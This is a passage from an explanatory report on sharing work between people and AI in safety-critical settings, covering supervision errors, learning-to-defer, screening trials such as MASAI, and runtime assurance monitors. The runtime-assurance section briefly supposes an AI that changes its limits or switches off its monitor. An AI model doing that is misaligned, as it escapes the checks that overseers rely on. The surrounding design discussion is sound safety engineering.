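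This study links over-trust to automation whose performance does not vary, though engineers often cite it as proof that people over-trust very reliable machines. Among the people with constant automation, it made no significant difference whether the system caught 14 malfunctions or 9. Even the better system missed one malfunction in eight, so it was far less reliable than an AI that errs once in a thousand outputs. The researchers suggested that complacency could also limit systems that are 99% to 100% reliable, but they did not test any.

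A supervisor may also check less for sensible reasons. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a mathematical model of a worker who decides how long to check an AI's work. Its main result is easy to derive if each extra minute of checking catches a fixed fraction of the remaining errors, so that a share e^(−αs) is left after s minutes. Suppose the AI errs with probability p, each minute of checking costs c, and each escaped error costs L. The worker then minimises cs + Lp·e^(−αs), which is smallest when p·e^(−αs) = c/(αL).

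The left-hand side is the rate at which errors escape, and the right-hand side does not contain p. A better AI therefore saves the worker time without reducing the number of errors that escape. If the supervisor in the earlier example catches 90% of errors at p = 0.001, the model implies that they would catch only 80% at p = 0.0005, so one error per 10,000 outputs escapes in both cases. Once the AI's error rate falls below c/(αL), checking is no longer worth the worker's effort, and further improvements in the AI do reduce the number of errors that escape.

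This result holds for some shapes of the detection curve but not others. *Counting the Bandages* tests two of the model's predictions on AI reviewers, so it is not yet clear whether people behave as the model predicts.

### The low-prevalence effect

People are also more likely to miss things that are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of trials and 30% when they appeared in 1% of trials.

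*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect in data from students who searched images of white blood cells for cancerous ones. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them. A supervisor who missed that share of the AI's errors would have a q of 0.49. With the other values in the table at 0.001 and 0.0005, the pair would do no better than the AI alone.

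*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the amount of evidence people wanted before reporting one (the criterion) rose sharply (g = −1.80, 95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46), but their ability to tell targets from distractors (sensitivity) did not reliably change (g = 0.13). Professional searchers such as radiologists did not reliably differ from novices.

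For a supervised AI, this means that q and f fall together, so the total failure rate can drop while the most serious failures become more common. If the supervisor with q = 0.9 and f = 0.0005 becomes more reluctant to overrule the AI, and q falls to 0.7, then f falls to about 0.00003 on the standard model of such decisions, with unchanged sensitivity. The pair now fails at about 0.0003 instead of 0.0006, although the supervisor misses three times as many of the AI's errors. If a missed error is ten times as bad as a wrong overrule, however, the expected harm roughly doubles.

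The laboratory evidence may not transfer exactly. Most comparisons used targets that appeared in 2% to 5% of trials, and few went below 1%, whereas an AI with p = 0.001 makes an error in 0.1% of its outputs. Telling people after every trial whether they were right made the effect larger, and few operators get such feedback. Caruso and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, which could have inflated the average.

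It is unclear whether making people search longer would help. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to drifting attention. In *No stone unturned*, people who had to turn virtual cubes to find a letter missed it more often when it was rare, although they did not give up sooner.

Planting known targets has worked better. Becker and colleagues mixed 50 trials with a known target into 250 ordinary ones and told people after each planted trial whether they had found it. People then found more of the real targets without reporting more false ones. Airport security does something similar by adding fake weapon images to X-rays of passengers' bags. Designers could also plant known errors in an AI's output. But the method helped mainly with targets that resembled the planted ones, so it would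 help least with errors nobody has anticipated.

### Errors that operator and AI share

An operator and an AI often make errors that are not independent, because they look at the same data. If a tank's level gauge sticks at full, for example, both see a full tank even when it is not. If a person alone gets 1 in 100 cases wrong and an AI gets 1 in 1,000 wrong, multiplying the two rates to conclude that both fail in 1 case in 100,000 is correct only if their errors are independent.

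Adding more people does not solve this if they share a bias. Epping and colleagues took the majority vote of seven students on each cell image. This reduced errors in most conditions, but when 10% of the cells were cancerous, the vote missed more of them than a single student did. This happens because, if each of three people is right with probability x, the majority is right with probability x³ + 3x²(1 − x), which is lower than x whenever x is below one half.

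A second AI can also make joint failures more likely. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams of people who answered quiz questions with help from two AIs. The teams gave up a correct answer only 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% of the time when both AIs agreed on a wrong answer. When one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team rejected correct advice 64.5% of the time. People treated agreement as independent confirmation, which it may not be if the AIs learned from similar data.

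In the benefit-payment simulation, reviewing only the cases the AI flagged brought 21 jurisdictions to their target error rate, even when the AI flagged every error of the kinds it could detect. Adding ordinary reviews of unflagged cases raised that number to 27, because reviewers could find errors of kinds the AI never flags. To reduce the blind spots they share with an AI, operators likewise need a source of information that does not pass through it, such as a separate gauge or a person in the field.

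Safety analysts have long had a way to account for dependent failures. Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives formulas for the probability that a second action fails once the first has failed. Under what the handbook calls high dependence, an independent failure probability of N becomes (1 + N)/2. A supervisor who would independently miss 10% of errors would then miss 55%, enough to make the pair in the example slightly worse than the AI alone. Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, proposes treating AI as a dependent failure in safety analysis, but hardly develops the idea.

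q is the share of the AI's own errors that the person catches, so it includes this dependence if designers measure it on those errors. If they measure it on invented errors, they will probably overestimate q.

### Showing that a failure rate is low

All these calculations use a value for p. Suppose an AI passes n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is r, the chance of this is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound on r is the value that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n·ln(1 − r) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − r) is close to −r when r is small, r ≈ 3/n. One failure in the n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

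| Failure rate to show | Testing needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 0.001 per output | 3,000 outputs |
| 1 in a million per output | 3 million outputs |
| 1 in a billion per hour | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

The last row is the usual standard for catastrophic failures in airliners. In 1993 Butler and Finelli of NASA used this kind of reasoning to argue that testing alone cannot show that software meets such a standard. Building several versions of the software does not solve the problem, because engineers would have to show that the versions fail independently, which takes just as much testing.

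AI falls far short of these standards. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) contrasts the 94% accuracy that AI engineers talk about with the failure rate of around one in a million that nuclear process control needs. A bound on the failure rate holds only for the version and conditions that engineers tested, so they must test each new version of the model from the beginning. Valiaveedu suggests estimating a separate failure probability for each range of inputs, such as each temperature band. This is more informative but requires enough tests in every range.

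Bye and Valiaveedu both suggest relying less on the AI. If a conventional protection system takes over whenever the AI leaves safe limits, the safety claim can depend mainly on that system, which engineers know how to analyse. The plant has this protection however reliable the AI is, but a less reliable AI triggers it more often.

### Human error probabilities

Engineers estimate the human rates q and f through human reliability analysis. A human error probability is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error. Some values come from plant and simulator records, and the rest come from expert judgement. The analyst starts from a nominal value for a type of task and adjusts it for conditions such as stress, time pressure, training and the quality of the procedures.

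Swain and Guttmann express the uncertainty in each error probability with an error factor. Multiplying and dividing the probability by this factor gives its upper and lower bounds, so a probability of 0.003 with an error factor of 3 lies between 0.001 and 0.009. The range can be wide even in heavily studied work. *The message matters* cites an estimate that initial screening misses 20% to 40% of breast cancers.

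Bye expects existing methods to work for people who supervise AI, since most modern ones start from the person's role rather than the technology. He also asks whether people can still step in after only monitoring for a long time, which affects q directly. Older methods also have difficulty with f, because they deal best with steps that people leave out, and overruling a correct AI is a wrong action that someone chooses to take.

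This uncertainty can be large enough that designers cannot tell whether a supervisor helps at all. Suppose the f of 0.0005 in the earlier example came from such an analysis, with an error factor of 3. The true f could then be from about 0.00017 to 0.0015, and the pair's failure rate from 0.0003 to 0.0016, compared with 0.001 for the AI alone. Designers can narrow this range by measuring f in a simulator, because nearly every output is correct and so could be wrongly overruled. About 3,300 correct outputs without a wrong overrule would show that f is below the break-even value of 0.0009. Measuring q takes far longer, because at p = 0.001 the AI produces only about one real error per thousand outputs.

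## Passing single cases to a person when the AI is likely to be wrong

Under deferral, the AI decides the cases it is likely to get right and passes the others to a person, who no longer has to check every output. Nobody checks the cases the AI keeps, so the result depends on how well the system chooses which ones to pass on.

### Chow's reject option

The idea predates modern AI. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), by the engineer C. K. Chow, is about machines that recognise patterns, such as printed letters, and can decline to answer.

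Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c, which lies between 0 and 1, for rejecting a case. If the machine's best answer has probability a of being right, the average penalty for answering is 1 − a. The machine should therefore reject the case when 1 − a > c, that is, when a < 1 − c. With c = 0.05, it answers only when its best answer is at least 95% likely to be right.

Chow also showed that designers can calculate the machine's error rate from the number of cases it rejects at each threshold, without checking its answers. If they lower c slightly, the newly rejected cases are those whose chance of error is almost exactly c. At c = 0.05, every 100 extra rejections therefore remove about five errors. Adding up these steps gives the error rate.

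This works only if the machine's probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when those probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each possible answer.

### Allowing for the person's mistakes

Chow's model assigns the same loss to every rejected case. In practice a person has to decide those cases, and makes more mistakes on some than on others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) extended the model to account for these differences in *Predict Responsibly* and called the result learning to defer. They proved that it reduces to Chow's model when the person's expected loss is the same on every case.

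Their example is an AI that looks for melanoma and is poor at recognising the unpigmented kind. Under Chow's rule, it would pass these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the AI should decide despite its uncertainty. The AI should also pass on more cases of an illness the doctor knows well, including some it is fairly confident about.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the rule that minimises the errors of the whole system. Let a(x) be the chance that the AI's best answer to case x is right, h(x) the chance that the person is right, and c the cost of asking, measured in errors. If the AI decides, the expected cost is 1 − a(x). If the person decides, it is 1 − h(x) + c. The system should therefore do the following:

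**Defer when h(x) − a(x) > c**

If c is 0.02, designers accept up to 50 requests to a person to prevent one error. The value of c accounts for the person's time and, in a plant, the delay while an operator works out what is happening. At this value, an AI that is 95% likely to be right should pass on a case that the person is 99% likely to get right. An AI that is only 60% likely to be right should still keep a case if the person is 55% likely to get it right.

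The rule counts an error by the person and an error by the AI as equally bad. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) gives a more general penalty for asking the person, which averages α(1 − h(x)) + β, where α weights the person's errors and β is a fixed penalty per request.

### How the system learns the rule

Engineers don't know a(x) or h(x), so they have to estimate them from past cases. For each case they need the input, the correct answer and the person's answer.

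An ordinary AI classifier that chooses among K answers divides a total share of 1 among them and gives the answer with the largest share. Mozannar and Sontag add one more option, deferral, which competes for the same total. If s_y is the share of the correct answer and s_d the share of deferral, training minimises this quantity, summed over all cases:

**−log s_y − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × log s_d**

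The first term is small when the AI gives the correct answer a large share. The second applies only to cases the person got right, and it is small when deferral has a large share. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the AI's best answer gets a share of a/(1 + h) and deferral gets h/(1 + h), where a is the chance that the AI's best answer is right and h is the chance that the person is right. The system therefore defers exactly when h is greater than a. If the AI is right 80% of the time and the person 95%, the shares are 0.41 and 0.49, so the system defers. If the AI is right 99% of the time, they are 0.51 and 0.49, so the AI answers the case itself.

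A simpler method trains the AI in the usual way, trains a second model to predict when the person will be right, and compares the two models' outputs to decide who handles each case. Mozannar and Sontag object that the AI then uses capacity on cases the person will handle anyway. Their example has two groups of cases. The person is always right on the larger group, and the AI is too simple to learn both. The AI learns neither group well when it is trained separately, but when it is trained together with the deferral rule, it learns the smaller group and defers on the larger one.

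Both teams tested their methods largely on simulated decision-makers. Madras and colleagues explain that real decision data are hard to obtain and evaluate. The two teams' experiments therefore show that the training works, but give little evidence of how well an expert's past answers predict future ones.

### An example with 1,000 cases

Suppose 800 of 1,000 cases are easy and 200 are hard. The AI is right on 99% of the easy cases and 80% of the hard ones, and the person is right on 95% of each kind.

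| Arrangement | Errors on easy cases | Errors on hard cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 8 | 40 | 48 |
| Person decides everything | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| AI decides easy cases, person decides hard ones | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| The same, but the system marks 50 hard cases as easy | 8 | 17.5 | 25.5 |

The person's advantage, h − a, is 0.15 on hard cases and −0.04 on easy ones, so the system should pass the hard cases to the person whenever the burden of asking is less than the harm of 0.15 errors. The person then handles 200 cases and prevents 30 errors, about one for every seven cases.

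In the last row, the AI keeps 50 hard cases and gets 10 of them wrong, while the person gets 7.5 of the other 150 wrong. Failing to pass on a quarter of the hard cases raises the total to about 25 errors and loses a quarter of the benefit.

### Calibration

An AI is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. Deferral relies on calibration because designers usually take a(x) from the AI's own confidence. The AI is poorly calibrated on the 50 misjudged cases in the example, since it assigns them 99% confidence but gets only 80% right.

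The AI's confidence has to vary with the difficulty of the case as well as be calibrated. The AI in the example is right on 952 of the 1,000 cases. If it stated a confidence of 95.2% for every case, it would be perfectly calibrated overall, but the system could not distinguish the hard cases from the easy ones and would never defer to a person.

Engineers can check calibration only on data they already have. On unfamiliar inputs, such as images from a new scanner, the AI still produces a confidence score, but the score may no longer match how often the AI is right. This can happen even within the conditions the system was designed for.

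In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography AI on 9,266 cases at 12 screening sites in London, without letting it affect patients' care. They had used data from 2016 to set the score above which the AI would recall a woman for further tests. In 2023, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks they reset the threshold, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

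The AI's ability to rank women by risk had hardly changed. The area under the curve, which measures how often an AI scores a case with cancer above one without, was 0.98 on both the old and the new data. But the scores as a whole had shifted, so the old threshold was misplaced. A threshold on such a score for deferring cases to a person would be misplaced for the same reason.

Kelly and colleagues noticed the problem quickly because the AI recalled too many women. A shift towards overconfidence would be harder to notice, because the system would defer fewer cases and seem to save staff time until the errors were discovered. Even a shift that increases recalls is hard to track, since the mix of women varied considerably from week to week.

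### Limited staff time

If the person in the example has time for only 100 cases, the AI has to keep half of the hard cases. If the system chooses which half at random, there are 33 errors, with 8 on easy cases, 20 on the hard cases the AI keeps and 5 on the hard cases the person takes.

The system can do better if it knows which hard cases the AI is most likely to get wrong. Suppose the AI is right on 70% of one half of the hard cases and 90% of the other. If the system sends the first half to the person, there are 23 errors, of which 8 are on easy cases, 10 are on the hard cases the AI keeps, and 5 are the person's. When the person's time is limited, the system should therefore rank cases by h(x) − a(x), the person's chance of being right minus the AI's, and send the person the highest-ranked cases first until the time runs out.

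This has the same effect as raising c. The person's advantage is 0.25 on the hardest 100 cases and 0.05 on the next 100, so any c between those values sends exactly the hardest 100 to the person. Madras and colleagues' model allows such a penalty on each deferral, and engineers could raise it until the staff can handle the deferred cases. Selective classification instead limits the share of cases an AI may decline. Both methods control an average, but the number of hard cases changes from day to day. On a busy day, either cases have to wait or the threshold has to rise, and then the AI decides cases it would have passed on the day before.

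Counting cases also overstates the time saved, because the remaining cases take longer. Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing one of two human readers with the AI, using the records of 115,973 women. Ordinary readings fell by 46.4%, but readings to settle disagreements rose by 60.3%, so total reading time fell by only 32.1%.

The person's chance of being right also depends on who is on duty. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) extends the theory to experts who change over time. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites recent work on practical problems such as past cases that lack an expert's answer, controlling how much work each party receives, and data that change over time.

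### When people see only the hard cases

The example assumes that the person does equally well on easy and hard cases, but cases that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too. A person who averages 95% might be right on 97% of easy cases and 87% of hard ones. The system would then make 34 errors instead of 18. If the person were right on only 80% of the hard cases, deferral would prevent no errors.

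Deferral may also change how well the person performs. Engineers estimate h(x) from records in which people saw the full mix of cases. A radiologist who receives only suspicious images sees cancer more often, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect, so they will probably miss fewer cancers and raise more false alarms than radiologists did in those records. They also no longer see easy cases that give them a rest between difficult ones and remind them what normal looks like, and clinicians may lose skill over time.

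Most of this evidence is indirect, so designers should measure people's accuracy on the deferred cases once the system is running. They could also send people some cases the AI would have kept, which would restore part of the usual mix and check the AI's confident answers. But this check would be slow, because in the example a sample of 40 easy cases would contain an AI error less than half the time.

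### CoDoC

Google researchers built CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), a deferral system for medical images described in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. An earlier preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), explains that hospitals often cannot alter a diagnostic AI because of regulation or intellectual property. CoDoC therefore leaves the AI unchanged and uses only its confidence score to decide when to defer to a clinician.

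To set up CoDoC, engineers need the AI's score, the clinicians' conclusion and whether the patient had the disease for each past case. CoDoC estimates how the scores are distributed among patients with and without the disease, depending on what the clinicians concluded. It then calculates whether the clinicians or the AI are more likely to be right at each score, and defers to the clinicians where they have the advantage. Designers choose how much weight to give to missed disease and to false alarms.

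CoDoC smooths these distributions because there are few cases of disease to learn from. The British breast-screening data for this step included only 243 cancers among 12,169 cases. With so few cancers, many thresholds fit the past cases equally well but may perform very differently on new ones.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on the records of 25,856 women from two English screening centres. They reported 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers with arbitration, at the same rate of cancer detection, and 66% less work for clinicians. The closest setting in their results table raises specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the system clears, from 96.1% to 96.9%. This cuts false positives by about a fifth, so the reduction depends on the setting.

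On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5–15% with three of five commercial AI systems. Dvijotham and colleagues showed that no deferral strategy based on the confidence score could have produced a significant improvement with the other two. Deferral based on a score can help only if clinicians outperform the AI in some range of scores, so designers should check for such a range before building a deferral system.

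All these results come from past records. No clinician received a case because CoDoC had deferred it, so the tests could not measure how clinicians perform on the cases it would send them.

### The MASAI trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was a randomised trial with working radiologists in southwest Sweden. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram, but in the trial an AI decided how many read each one. The AI, a commercial product called Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

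For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists read the images themselves before displaying these marks. The researchers told them to recall women in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

MASAI tested whether an AI can direct scarce expert attention to the cases that need it. It did not test full deferral, in which the AI would clear some women alone, because a radiologist read every examination.

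Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers. The table combines the 2025 results with the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. The interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

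| | AI-supported screening | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false positives.

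The evidence on interval cancers is less clear. Their rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, and the upper limit of 1.18 falls just within that margin. Lund University reported 12% fewer interval cancers, but the data also fit no change or a modest increase. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, calls the reduction non-significant.

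The gain in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found, which was 338 of 420 with AI and 262 of 355 without. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Apart from chance, the most likely explanation is that many of the extra cancers would otherwise have been found at a later screening, or never. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, which are among the least likely to cause harm. This suggests that most of the extra cancers were worth finding.

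Radiologists saw the risk score while reading. Hernström and colleagues intended this to counteract the low-prevalence effect by making radiologists more cautious about recalling women with low scores and more alert to cancer in women with high scores. Seeing the score could also have made radiologists follow the AI too readily, but they recalled only 38.9% of the women in the top 1%, despite the instruction. The trial tested the score, the marks and the routing together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

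The main risk of the routing is that a single radiologist misses a cancer that a second would have caught. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, 69 of 949 cancers found at screening had an AI score below 10, and 21 of those 69 had been selected by only one of the two radiologists. If each radiologist was equally likely to be the one reading alone, single reading would have missed about 10 of the 949 cancers, or 1%. This is small compared with the 29% gain in the Swedish trial, though the two programmes differ.

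In the Norwegian study, only 40% of interval cancers scored 10, so a rule like MASAI's would have sent the other 60% to one reader. A second reader might not have found them either, since both radiologists had missed them at screening.

MASAI tested one AI system with one make of mammography machine in one country, and, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves breast cancer screening*, its radiologists were fairly experienced. Updating the same AI can also change who gets a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared version 1.7, which MASAI used, with version 2.1. It found that the share of screen-detected cancers with a score of 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, while the share of interval cancers with that score stayed at about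 45%. A hospital that uses the trial's threshold with the newer version is therefore applying a different rule from the one the trial tested.

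## Changing the division when the system or its surroundings change

When a sensor fails or a road floods, the AI may become worse at every case at once. Deferring single cases to a person while the AI handles the rest is then not enough, and the whole function has to move to another party until conditions recover. Designers prepare for this by deciding in advance which states the system can be in and who does what in each.

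### From readings to an allocation

The system measures its own condition and its surroundings, classifies its state from those measurements, and applies the division of responsibility that designers chose for that state.

Suppose an AI controls the flow of feedwater into a steam generator, where three gauges measure the water level. A conventional controller, which sets the valve by a fixed formula, is ready to replace the AI, and a separate protection system can trip the reactor. One possible allocation is:

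| State | How the system recognises it | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The gauges agree, the level is in its usual band and the inputs resemble those engineers tested | AI controls the flow, operator supervises |
| Degraded | One gauge has failed and the other two agree | Conventional controller controls the flow, AI may suggest settings |
| Emergency | The level is close to a safety limit | Protection system trips the reactor |
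| Unknown | The readings fit none of the other states | Conventional controller runs the plant at reduced power while the operator looks for the cause |

The system should check for an emergency first, and treat its state as normal only if the readings pass every test for normal operation. If designers instead define "normal" as the absence of known faults, an unanticipated fault counts as normal and the AI stays in control.

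"Emergency" may also be too broad a category. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) match four kinds of oversight to conditions in critical infrastructure such as power grids. The machine acts alone in routine operation and when it has milliseconds to stop an electrical failure from spreading. People supervise steady running, approve each step when restoring service, and set the goals and limits in an unprecedented crisis. Under this scheme, the machine handles fast, familiar faults, while people handle slow, unfamiliar ones. Sharma and Pursiainen argue for the scheme but do not test it, and they acknowledge that stress and information overload impair human judgement in a crisis.

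*A Generalized Framework for Human-Machine Function Allocation* (Huang, She and colleagues, 2024) turns such rules into scores. In its examples, which use illustrative numbers, a person's suitability for a function falls to 40 if the time available is marginal and to 0 if it is inadequate. A failed machine scores 0. If it is too hot even for the machine, the task has to stop. Huang and colleagues also write that nobody has really practised dynamic allocation in complex safety-critical systems, which is hard to reconcile with the warships and fighter aircraft described below.

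### Keeping the switch stable

If the conventional controller takes over when the water level falls below 40% and returns control when it rises above 40%, control will switch back and forth every few seconds while the level hovers around 40%. Designers prevent this by using two thresholds, for example by having the controller take over at 40% and return control at 45%.

They can also require a reading to persist. Suppose a gauge gives one reading a second and noise alone pushes 1% of readings past the threshold. That is 864 false readings a day, each of which could cause a switch. If the system waits for three in a row, and the noise in each reading is independent, a false switch happens about once every 12 days. Waiting also delays a necessary switch by two seconds, which matters little for a water level but a lot for a car on a motorway. Noise often lasts longer than one reading, so the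 real improvement is smaller.

Switching to the safer controller too late usually does more harm than switching back too late, so the delay can be short before switching to it and long before switching back. The controller taking over should also start from the valve's current position, because a sudden jump would disturb the water level.

### The operational design domain and its monitors

An AI system's normal state corresponds to its operational design domain, the stated conditions in which engineers designed it to work. For a driverless taxi, these may include the area, road types, speed, weather and time of day.

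A car can leave the domain it was designed for, for instance by turning onto a type of road that its engineers excluded, and a map is usually enough to prevent this. Conditions can also change around the car, as when rain floods a street. The car then needs a monitor to detect the change, and the monitor can respond only to conditions that sensors can measure.

Sensor health monitors check that a signal arrives on time, is within the possible range and varies as a live signal should. A level gauge stuck at full fails only the last check. But the reading is also steady when the tank really is full, so this check can raise false alarms.

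Monitors for unfamiliar inputs compare each new input with the data on which engineers trained and tested the AI, and raise an alarm when the difference is too large. They are needed because the AI's own confidence can be misleading on such inputs. However, they miss dangerous changes that look small. For example, a flooded street can look much like a wet one. According to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026), Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May 2026 after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. After a software update, another drove into a flooded street in Atlanta.

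A third kind of monitor compares separate channels, such as the three level gauges, and rejects the one that disagrees with the other two. MCAS could not do this because it relied on a single sensor. If each gauge fails with a probability of 0.001 in some period, and the failures are independent, the probability that at least two fail is about 3 in a million. But if one failure in a hundred comes from a cause that affects all three gauges, such as ice, that adds another 10 in a million. Shared causes then account for most of the probability, and the monitor may not detect these failures, since gauges that fail in the same way still agree.

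Any monitor can also raise mostly false alarms when the events it detects are rare. Suppose a system leaves its domain in one minute out of 10,000, and its monitor detects 95% of these exits and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal minutes. In a million minutes, the monitor catches 95 exits, misses 5 and raises 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. Designers can accept such a monitor if its alarm only slows a car down, but not if it stops the car in traffic.

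### Critical-event triggers

Some changes are clear enough for designers to tie the switch to a single event. Inagaki calls this a critical-event strategy and distinguishes three kinds of logic:

- In emergency logic, the automation acts without waiting for anyone. If a reactor's cooling system suddenly loses pressure, for example, it starts emergency cooling by itself. Inagaki puts this at level 7 or higher.
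- In executive logic, the automation carries out the steps leading up to the decision and the operator approves the last one. It would line up the valves and pumps and then ask whether to start. This is level 5.
- In automated display logic, the automation takes over the less important display tasks, such as sorting minor alarms, so that the operator can concentrate on the pressure loss.

Inagaki also puts the third kind, display logic, at level 7 or higher, even though it looks the most modest, because the computer judges which tasks are unimportant and operators usually have no part in that judgement. Operators can refuse a bad suggestion under executive logic, but they may never learn that display logic has hidden an important alarm.

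The Aegis combat system, which defends US Navy ships against aircraft and missiles, combines several of these arrangements. It operates under a small set of rules and has three modes. In manual mode, the operator controls everything. In "automatic special" mode, the system prepares the weapon but the operator has to press the fire button, which resembles executive logic. In fully automated mode, the ship defends itself without the operator, as in emergency logic, because a person may not have time to act. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, for example, covers 15 kilometres in 50 seconds, and the crew would have to detect it, identify it and fire within that time.

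Inagaki considers critical-event strategies the easiest to build, because they only require detecting the event. These strategies assume that the event will overload the operator. But the same event may overload one operator and not another, so some systems measure the operator's workload instead. Critical-event strategies also respond only to events that someone has defined in advance.

### Runtime assurance

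Bye and Valiaveedu suggested letting a conventional protection system take over whenever an AI leaves safe limits, a design engineers call runtime assurance. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. In Simplex, a complex controller that performs well but cannot be fully verified runs the system, and a monitor switches to a simple, verified controller when a safety boundary is near.

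The boundary has to leave the simple controller enough room to recover. Suppose an AI fills a tank whose level must stay below 10 metres, and the level can rise by at most 0.05 metres a second. The simple controller only closes the inlet valve, which takes 20 seconds. The level can rise another 0.5 metres while the valve closes at a steady rate. The monitor checks the level once a second, so the level can rise another 0.05 metres between checks, and the gauge may be wrong by 0.1 metres. The monitor therefore has to switch to the simple controller at 10 − 0.5 − 0.05 − 0.1 = 9.35 metres.

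This calculation does not depend on how the AI chooses its commands. The tank will not overflow even if the commands are absurd, as long as the monitor, gauge and valve work. Sharma and Pursiainen note that a 2024 report by the standards bodies ISO and IEC describes the same approach of placing conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment.

Nobody has to react in time, since the fallback is another machine. Inagaki describes a combat aircraft system that applies the same idea to a human pilot. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the computer warns the pilot to pull up, and if the pilot does not respond, it takes control and pulls up itself.

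Something outside the AI must enforce a boundary for it to hold, because an AI that could change the limit or switch off the monitor could also cross the boundary. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the European Union's AI Act calls, where relevant, for high-risk systems to have built-in constraints that they cannot override.

Runtime assurance cannot protect against changes that make its physical assumptions false. If the tank's valve sticks and takes 40 seconds to close, the level could reach 10.5 metres. Runtime assurance also fails if the monitor and the AI rely on the same faulty gauge.

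The boundary must also be something the monitor can measure without relying on the AI's judgement. A car can measure its distance from an obstacle directly, but to detect a closed lane it has to interpret cones and signs, which is the step most likely to go wrong. According to Ynet's *איבדו שליטה*, filings with the US road safety regulator show that at least 13 Waymo cars entered closed work zones in April and May 2026, seven of them in the San Francisco area on a single day. A simple braking controller could have kept those cars from hitting anything in their path, but it could not have detected that they were in a closed work zone.

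Finally, a system can stay within its boundary and still not do its job, as when an AI avoids overflowing a tank by never opening the valve to fill it.

### Fallback states

When no controller can keep operating the system, it needs a fallback state, a condition safe enough to hold until someone repairs the system or takes over. A reactor's fallback state is shutdown, but its fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. Cooling must therefore continue, and designers must assign responsibility for that too. An aircraft in flight has no such state, so a controller or pilot must keep flying it until it lands.

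A car can stop, but how safe that is depends on where it stops and how many other cars are stopping at the same time.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may also ask a remote assistant to confirm that it can go. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the assistants answer requests from a car, whose software can use or reject the advice. They do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. This is a form of deferral in which the car's fallback is to stay stopped while the person decides.

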